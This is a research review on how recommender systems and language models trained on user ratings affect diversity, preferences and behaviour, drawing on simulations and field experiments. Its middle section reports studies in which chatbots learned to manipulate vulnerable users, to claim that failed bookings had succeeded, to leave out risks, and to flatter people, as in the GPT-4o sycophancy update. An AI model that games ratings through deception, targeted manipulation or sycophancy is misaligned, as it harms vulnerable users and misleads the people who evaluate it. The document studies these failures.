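Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, started from real records instead of invented tastes. One dataset contained Amazon purchases by 1,021 Americans across 1,448 kinds of product, and the other contained the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm across 9,254 artists. The team trained eight recommenders on the early months of each dataset, then simulated two years of shopping and listening, retraining the recommenders every month. On each simulated day, the users who were active in the real data chose the same number of items as they had that day in reality.

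For each choice, the user took something from the recommender's top 20 with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently, by a formula. The team tried adoption rates of 0 (users ignored the recommender), 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (users chose only from its top 20). They ran each configuration five times.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when people consume all items equally and approaches 1 when nearly all consumption goes to a single item. They calculated it for each person (the individual Gini) and for everyone's consumption combined (the collective Gini).

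| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Collective concentration, from no adoption to full adoption | Rose with most systems, from 0.71 to 0.95 with SpectralCF | Changed little |
| Similarity between users, from no adoption to full adoption | More than doubled with three systems | Rose by about 15% at most |
| Variety in each person's consumption after two years, from no adoption to full adoption | Mostly rose slightly | Rose sharply with all systems |
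| Variety in each person's consumption over time | Fell at every adoption rate | Fell at every adoption rate |

The recommender SpectralCF, which looks for broad patterns in the network linking users to items, had the largest effect on Amazon. Raising its adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. ItemKNN, a simple system that recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, instead spread some demand to niche products. On Last.fm, it left users slightly less alike than if they had ignored it.

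The difference between the datasets is partly due to size. Last.fm users had far more artists to choose from relative to the number of listeners, so their histories overlapped less to begin with. The Amazon categories are also broad, so two shoppers who buy coffee count as alike even if they buy different brands.

### The diversity paradox

The table shows what researchers call the diversity paradox. Recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied while making consumption across the population less varied.

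A small example shows how this can happen. Four people each buy nine units of a different staple (bread, fish, rice or eggs) and one packet of coffee a month. A recommender then promotes coffee, and each person switches to five units of their staple and five packets of coffee. Each basket is now evenly split, so the individual Gini falls from 0.4 to 0. But coffee's share of all purchases rises from 10% to 50%, and the collective Gini rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

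Largely the same team had reported this pattern a few months earlier in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025). As adoption rose, the individual Gini fell by between 11% and 35% on Amazon data, while the collective Gini increased for most systems. Nearly all the increase in individual variety was among medium and heavy buyers. Full adoption of LightGCN made users 110% more alike, whereas full adoption of NeuMF, the most accurate system tested, made them 33% less alike. In this test, therefore, good predictions did not require making users more alike.

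The 2026 paper argues that the paradox comes from comparing different adoption rates at a single moment, and it calls the apparent gain in individual variety "illusory". When the team followed each adoption rate through all 24 months, individual variety fell steadily on both datasets and with every recommender. The adoption rate mainly affected how varied people's consumption was at the start.

That conclusion seems too strong. Individual variety also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignored the recommender completely, so the recommender cannot have caused that decline. Comparing adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect, because it compares the same simulated people with and without recommendations. With most systems, people's consumption still narrowed over two years, but it ended up somewhat more varied than it would have been without recommendations.

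Some of the extra variety was admittedly shallow. With SpectralCF, Last.fm listeners mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

The narrowing at zero adoption probably comes from the formula for independent choices. It drew 40% of a user's options from items that were popular with everyone, 40% from the user's own past choices and 20% from unfamiliar items, so past choices affected later ones even without a recommender. This may be realistic, since people have habits and follow crowds, but the study assumes it and so can't count as evidence for it. The measure may also contribute, because a short history doesn't reveal a strong favourite. Someone who mostly buys coffee will usually look more varied after three purchases than after three hundred.

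Anyone who blames recommenders for narrowing people's lives has to show that variety would have declined less without them, not just that it declined over time.

### Is retraining to blame?

Even when a recommender makes people more alike, the feedback loop may not be the cause. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates the usual account of how the loop does this with two film fans. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama to both, both rate it highly, so the system recommends more drama and never gets the ratings that would show how they differ.

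They designed a correction for this. It gives extra weight to a rating if the system was unlikely to recommend that item, which makes the training data look more like ratings of randomly chosen items. To isolate the effect of the loop, they compared three versions of the same recommender. The first trained on responses to its own recommendations, as real systems do. The second did the same with the correction. The third recommended items in the normal way but trained on ratings of items picked at random, so its recommendations never affected its training data.

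In a simulation based on real film ratings, the version with an uncorrected feedback loop made users' recommendations more alike than the version trained on random items did, and the correction reduced this effect, consistent with the usual account. But in a simulation that recreated Chaney and colleagues' environment, the version trained on random items and the corrected version both homogenised users more than the version with the uncorrected loop did. Krauth and colleagues conclude that homogenisation "is not always caused by feedback effects" and that feedback can sometimes reduce it.

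This weakens Chaney and colleagues' explanation of why people became more alike than an ideal system would have made them, but it doesn't overturn the finding itself. Their comparison between training once and training every round changed two things at once, because a system that retrains uses more data and also more behaviour that it has influenced. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the design of the model can matter more than the feedback loop. They tested only one family of recommender, though, so their result is better treated as a counterexample than as a general rule.

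Barlacchi and colleagues' figures also suggest that a system's design affects how similar its users become. The three systems that more than doubled similarity among Amazon shoppers were SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR. In tests before the simulated loop began, these three recommended only 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the catalogue across all users, while the other five recommended between 39% and 71%. A system that offers everyone the same few dozen products will make shoppers more alike even without retraining.

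Developers should therefore check both how much of the catalogue a system uses and how it handles its own past influence. The correction was still worthwhile because it made predictions more accurate in both environments.

### Making people easier to please

In the simulations so far, recommendations changed what people did without directly changing their tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that can gain by changing the tastes themselves. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them respond more predictably. A system that maximises engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those preferences. This can happen without any engineer intending it, and engagement figures wouldn't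 reveal it.

The team built a simulation in which this strategy would work. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences pointed in certain other directions chose less randomly and so produced more engagement. Users also gradually adopted preferences that seemed convenient given what they expected the system to offer, an assumption the team adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

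One recommender considered only the user's next choice. A second used reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. This second recommender moved users strongly away from where they had started and gathered them in one region of the circle. The first did the same to a lesser degree, so ending long-term planning would reduce the problem but not remove it.

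To penalise harmful shifts, someone first has to decide which shifts are harmful. Carroll and colleagues avoid a full definition by listing a few "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to be a problem, and treating large departures from them as suspicious. Their two baselines are the preferences a user started with and the preferences the user would have developed if the system had shown random content, which they call "natural" shifts. They then ask how much users would have valued their chosen items under each baseline.

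| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all three values over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

In the second row, people look very satisfied with things their earlier selves would have considered worthless. The third row shows the remedy, which gives all three values equal weight in the system's reward. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

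That improvement is partly built in, since the third system learned to maximise the combined score. The 30% fall in engagement is more informative, though the researchers describe it as slight. Simulated engagement isn't the same as time spent in an app, but Kuaishou treated an increase of less than half a percent in app time as a success. A company that competes for attention would be unlikely to accept a loss near 30% voluntarily.

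Neither baseline is neutral. Someone who comes to love opera through a recommender has moved away from their starting preferences, and under the first baseline that change would count against the system. Random content, the second baseline, also influences people. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes and present it as a cautious starting point.

A platform also can't observe preferences directly, as the researchers could, so they tested whether a model could learn how preferences change from the kind of log platforms keep, which records what the system offered and what people chose. When they trained recommenders against this learned model, it correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But its estimate of the unpenalised system's combined score was 7.17, and the true score was 3.36. A company relying on such estimates could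 pick the safer system and still badly underestimate how harmful the other was.

The study shows that the incentive to manipulate users exists and that a learning system can act on it. It can't show that real recommenders do so, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded and, by their account, nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

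### What the imaginary users leave out

All these results depend on rules for how people choose, and the rules differ between studies. Chaney and colleagues' users never choose the same item twice, while Barlacchi and colleagues' users often do. As its authors acknowledge, the 2025 version of the Amazon simulation leaves out price, brand loyalty and the search for novelty, which matter a great deal in shops. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing one model of choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity.

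*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, 2021) argues that this variety of approaches, combined with poor reporting of methods, has made simulation studies of recommenders hard to interpret, generalise and replicate. The two Amazon studies are a small example of the problem. SpectralCF increased similarity only moderately in the first but was among the three strongest homogenisers in the second, although both studies used purchases from the same collection.

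More realistic simulated users would help, but *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) points out that they are at least as hard to build as good recommenders. It suggests using simple artificial users to probe extreme cases instead. Some researchers now use language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) takes this approach, but it does not check the simulated behaviour against real interaction data and runs each configuration only once. It warns against treating the size of the effects it reports as an estimate of what happens on real platforms.

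That warning applies to the other simulations as well. A doubling of similarity among simulated shoppers who accept every recommendation is weak evidence about shoppers who accept one in ten, and only randomised tests with real users can measure the effect on them. Simulations are more useful for testing general claims. One well-designed counterexample, such as Krauth and colleagues' result, is enough to refute the idea that retraining always makes people more alike.

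The simulations also don't model users' awareness of being recorded. The simulated users never click on something to train their feed, as many of the people Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed did, and they never avoid a video because of who might find out. These studies can therefore help explain homogenisation, but they provide no evidence about whether behavioural data make people more compliant.

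## Experiments that train language models on human ratings

In a training experiment, researchers take a working language model, reward it for people's approval and check what it has learned to do. The model is real even when the people are simulated, so these experiments are better evidence about today's chatbots than simulations of imaginary recommenders. They suggest that this training can have two side effects: models can learn to win approval by manipulating people, and their answers can become more alike.

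### Training a chatbot on thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the openings of about 128,000 conversations, including details about each user.
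2. The chatbot replied.
3. Another language model played the user and rated the replies.
4. A training algorithm made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.

The team repeated steps 2 to 4 until the ratings stopped rising. They chose four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
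|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket, with a hidden software error | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant short-term experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
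| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown little of it in most settings. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour.

### Why 2% of users is enough

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than have a chatbot encourage a relapse. The team therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Some had a background suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

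The model learned to identify gullible users even when they made up only 2% of all users. It encouraged their harmful desires and behaved well with everyone else. The result held when the backgrounds did not describe these users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

A chatbot trained to maximise positive ratings can gain by targeting even a small group of users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable and reward encouragement, while the other 980 reward sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. One that can tell the groups apart can get all 1,000 by exploiting the vulnerable users, so treating them properly is the best strategy only when the chatbot can't identify them. Ordinary personalisation relies on the same ability to tell users apart.

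To reduce the harm, the team mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harm only slightly in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began a subtler deception, asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

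Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often missed manipulation that targeted vulnerable users. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. An average over ordinary conversations can't reveal behaviour that a model shows only to a few people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is a later attempt to measure such manipulation directly.

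### What simulated users leave open

The experiment doesn't show how many real people reward harmful replies, or how clearly those people reveal that they would. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their result matters if even a small minority of people behave like the gullible users. That is a good argument that the danger is real, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. The team also couldn't train the model stably on conversations of up to ten steps, so they did not test slow manipulation. Paid raters should be harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

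El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They used another model to look for misleading product claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. These increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, and both exceptions concerned social media. There, the share of one model's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while the other's fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

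El and Zou's headline claim is that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain increased misleading claims by 5.7%, from 2.28% of sales pitches to 2.41%. Their test with real people is more useful. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, so the pitches that appealed to simulated customers also appealed somewhat to real ones.

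Meta has trained chatbots on feedback from real users and then tested them on the public. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then used this model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbots.

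| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Many of the hearts in the training data came at the end of warm, personal conversations, and the chatbots became more "bubbly". When the researchers trained the model too strongly for hearts, it ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions in the table also scored somewhat lower on helpfulness and safety, partly because people rarely reward refusals, even justified ones.

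This is reward hacking with real users, but it is much milder than encouraging drug use. The published results are averages, so they can't show whether the chatbot treated a vulnerable minority of users differently.

### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

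The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. It has not published a comparison with and without the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

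OpenAI's tests missed the problem, much as the benchmarks had missed Williams and colleagues' manipulative models. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to seek approval, because a high score could mean that the model is better or that it is more sycophantic.

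Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let personality problems block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It did not say it would stop training on ratings. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. The company instead blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but a longer horizon does not by itself protect users. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that planned for long-term engagement shifted its users' preferences the most.

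Sycophancy extends beyond that update. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of 11 models, which protected the user's self-image on average 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of cases, the models backed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same review reports that datasets of human preferences reward this behaviour and that training on them tends to amplify it.

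More recent models are still sycophantic, and the rate depends on how people access them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. The figures below come from the first of the study's test runs and show rates of moral sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user in a moral conflict.

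| Model | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.3% |

Researchers who test only the API could therefore badly misjudge what most people experience. The gaps might come from hidden instructions in the app as easily as from training, and the table doesn't show which.

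There is less evidence of harm to users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) mentions a study that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Because the researchers selected people who had been harmed, the logs can't show how often sycophancy leads to harm, or whether it caused the harm in these cases.

### A preference for the familiar

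The evidence that chatbots make people more alike concerns raters' preference for text that seems familiar. Flattery doesn't necessarily have this effect, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves them with their separate opinions.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this habit "typicality bias". They connect it with findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. To measure it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The team then checked whether raters found the more typical one more helpful, using this model of the reward:

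reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer)

The probability comes from a base model, a language model trained on ordinary text but not yet on human ratings. A positive α means raters favour typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a margin of 0.07.

Even a modest bias matters when many answers are equally good. In that case, training raises each answer's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 100%. As before, β is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a base model has five equally funny jokes about coffee, and α is 0.57:

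| Joke | Before training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 36% | 73% |
| B | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| C | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| D | 15% | 12% | 1% |
| E | 10% | 6% | Under 1% |

No rater disliked joke E. It nearly vanishes because it was slightly unusual to begin with.

The table probably exaggerates the effect for longer texts, because the researchers estimated α from probabilities per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula for γ uses the probability of the whole answer. Some of what they measured may also not deserve to be called "bias", because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often conventional.

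Other evidence also points to the later stages of training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely. The models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls, and the paper traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. That training involves more than human ratings, so typicality bias is one cause among several.

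### Seventy models and one river

If raters everywhere like familiar text, models from rival companies could end up sounding alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, with 50 answers per model to each request. NeurIPS (2025), a leading AI conference, gave the study one of its best-paper awards.

The team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When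 the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores lack a fair comparison. The original study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 mark.

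The effect is smaller once this criticism is taken into account, but it remains. Pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The problem also hadn't faded with newer releases. A newer set of 15 models had an average similarity of 0.805, and 80.5% of their metaphors for time included a river. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

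Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and many people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. The studies therefore show that models repeat themselves and one another, but not that their answers are less varied than those of the people whose writing they might replace.

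### Getting variety back

Users can recover some variety by changing what they ask for. Zhang and colleagues' method, also called Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. This increased the measured diversity of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Human judges agreed, rating the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Request | Rated variety |
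|---|---|
| One joke at a time | 1.83 |
| Several jokes at once | 2.93 |
| Several jokes with probabilities | 3.01 |

According to the figures in *Verbalized Sampling*, most of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once, though asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse.

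Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not check the quality of the answers.

Developers can also change the training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds markers for different kinds of answer to the model's input, so the model can learn several good responses instead of one. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the rating dataset of that name, preserves variety while a model practises maths and programming. Companies have a commercial reason to preserve this variety, because a model that always tries the same solution stops discovering better ones. But a company could train a model to prove a theorem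 in several ways without training it to describe a wedding in several ways.

### Writers who accept suggestions

Similar outputs from language models matter more if they change how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics from their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote and how they wrote it. The Indian participants gave up more of their own style than the Americans did, but gained less in efficiency.

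The writing became more homogeneous, but the writers weren't necessarily conforming, since they may have accepted suggestions just to save time. The experiment also compared writing with and without AI, so it can't separate the effect of human ratings from the effect of the mostly Western text that models learn from first.

In Padmakumar and He's 2024 study of essay writing, people who wrote with a model trained on human feedback produced essays that were more alike, while people who wrote with the base version did not. Most of the effect came from the text the model contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This suggests that, at least over a single essay, the model made the essays more alike by adding similar text, not by changing how people thought.

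Individual writers may still be better off. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some people AI-generated ideas for a short story. Judges rated those stories as more creative and enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore has a good reason to accept the help, even though readers as a group lose variety. A remedy that requires writers to ask for unusual ideas will therefore reach fewer people than one that developers build in by default.

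## Randomised experiments on feeds and personalised persuasion

A platform can measure how a system affects real people by giving a different version to some users at random. Because the assignment is random, any later difference between the groups comes from the system and not from the kinds of people who use it. Researchers can therefore observe how people respond, which they have to assume in simulations. These experiments usually last only a few weeks.

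### Two million random feeds

Kalra (2025) describes the most drastic of these experiments in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*. An Indian short-video app with about 200 million users, given the pseudonym TipTop, replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with posts picked at random, while 6 million others kept the normal feed. Kalra, an economist at Brown University, tracked "toxic" posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. To find them, Kalra combined the app's label for political posts with abuse scores from a Google tool.

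Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts. They also spent 35% less time in the app and viewed 14% fewer posts overall. If the mix of posts had stayed the same, toxic views would have fallen by 14%, so about half of the drop came from people viewing fewer posts.

The effect depended heavily on what people had watched before:

| Exposure to toxic posts before the experiment | Toxic posts seen in a month, personalised feed | Toxic posts seen in a month, random feed |
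|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 13 |
| Highest | 38 | About 19 |

The gap between these groups was 28 toxic posts a month with personalised feeds and about 6 with random feeds. Personalisation on this app therefore kept people's feeds different from one another rather than homogenising them. It also shielded some people from material they didn't want while showing plenty of it to others.

People with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Sharing fell less than views did because they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes in the two groups were indistinguishable, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about five percentage points. The users whose feeds changed most also reported spending more time on other apps.

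Kalra concludes that fixed tastes drive most of this behaviour and that changing the feed does little to alter them. The experiment supports this over one month. It provides less evidence about where the tastes came from, since the participants had already formed habits while using personalised feeds. If the old feed had changed their tastes over several years, a month of random videos might not reverse the change.

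### Podcasts and articles

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. About half got suggestions based mainly on the music they listened to. The rest got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their sex, age group and country. The researchers measured both how varied each person's listening was and how much listening differed from person to person.

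The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 29%, from about 7.7 to 9.9 per 100 users. To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s × ln(s)

Entropy is calculated here from the share of a person's listening that goes to each category, such as comedy or news. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. Differences between listeners rose by 6%.

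The 11.5% figure doesn't isolate the personalised shelf's effect on individual listeners, because the shelf also attracted 36% more listeners, and the newcomers may have had narrower tastes. The researchers therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have listened with either shelf, and found that the variety of what they listened to also fell.

This is the reverse of the diversity paradox in the simulations, where each person's consumption became more varied and the population's less so. Holtz and colleagues note that an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found roughly the simulated pattern. They suggest the results may differ partly because their own study counted categories, whereas Lee and Hosanagar counted individual products. But in their study, listening also became less concentrated on individual podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.69 to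 0.64. The comparison group is a likelier explanation, because a list of the ten most popular podcasts pushes everyone towards the same few shows, and almost any personal list would spread listeners out. Lee and Hosanagar instead studied the effect of introducing a recommender.

People offered a less varied selection of articles can also end up reading more widely. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, randomly assigned 2.14 million users of the Chinese app WeChat to receive articles chosen by an algorithm or shared by their contacts. They counted an article as new if the user had not clicked on its topic, one of 60, in the previous month. Articles from contacts were about 1.3% more likely to be new, but among the articles people opened, those chosen by the algorithm were 2.8% more likely to be new. This was probably because the algorithm was better at finding unfamiliar articles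 that suited the reader.

This result counts against the simplest "filter bubble" theory, in which a narrow feed automatically produces narrow reading. But the effects are small and the measure is crude. Users had clicked on an average of only 12.5 articles in the previous month, so many of the "new" topics were probably ones they already knew and liked. One of the researchers works for Tencent, which owns WeChat.

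### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the recommender on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users seems to have learned from an experiment and then changed what it did. None of the results above shows this happening.

In 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the recommender added points to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped adding points once one clip had appeared in a user's feed, so the campaign changed at most one recommendation per person, while a typical user gets about 400 a day.

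The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from the campaign group. During the campaign week, that group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time on it overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The increase in total use settled at around 1%, then disappeared after the sixth week.

Luo and colleagues propose this explanation:

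1. The recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and had little chance to discover its mistake.
2. The campaign pushed a celebrity clip into their feeds.
3. They responded to it, and the app logged the response.
4. The recommender updated its estimate of their tastes and changed their feeds after the campaign ended.

Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.5% during the campaign week and was still 0.6% higher over the next eight weeks. Categories popular with the same audience also gained. Games rose by almost 4%, from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, while books lost 2.4% of their share. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change in use, as expected if the campaign caused the difference.

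It's harder to tell whether the recommender picked up on existing tastes or helped create new ones. In almost every category, users in the campaign group played a larger share of the videos they were offered. The recommender may have matched videos to their tastes better, or the campaign may have made them keener on entertainment and the recommender then adjusted to their new behaviour. Either way, the company's well-being message produced training data for a system that rewards engagement.

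The size of the effect also deserves caution. Only 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of other users. If the clips caused the whole increase, the researchers estimate that people who saw one because of the campaign increased their late-night use by 93% of the normal average. That average includes the third of users who were never on the app at those hours, so the increase was probably smaller relative to these late-night users' own habits. It would still be a remarkable response to a clip of less than 30 seconds, and worth replicating before anyone treats it as typical.

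### What Twitter users said they wanted

Longer viewing doesn't show whether people are glad they watched. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 American Twitter users about this. Without changing anyone's feed, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged both sets in random order.

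The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| How readers felt about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 SD |
| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
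| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked. On politics, however, the ranking selected much angrier tweets, and readers valued them less. Twitter's own tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company looking only at time spent would have missed this difference.

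The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the tweets they said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This supports Epstein's worry that ranking by stated values could echo a person's existing views, although each third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets.

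### What personalisation is good for

Personalised recommendations also help people find things they like in a catalogue too large to search. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated the size of this benefit at Netflix, which offered American subscribers about 7,000 titles in 2025. They built a statistical model of what 2 million subscribers watched over 35 days, then used it to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones.

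| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |
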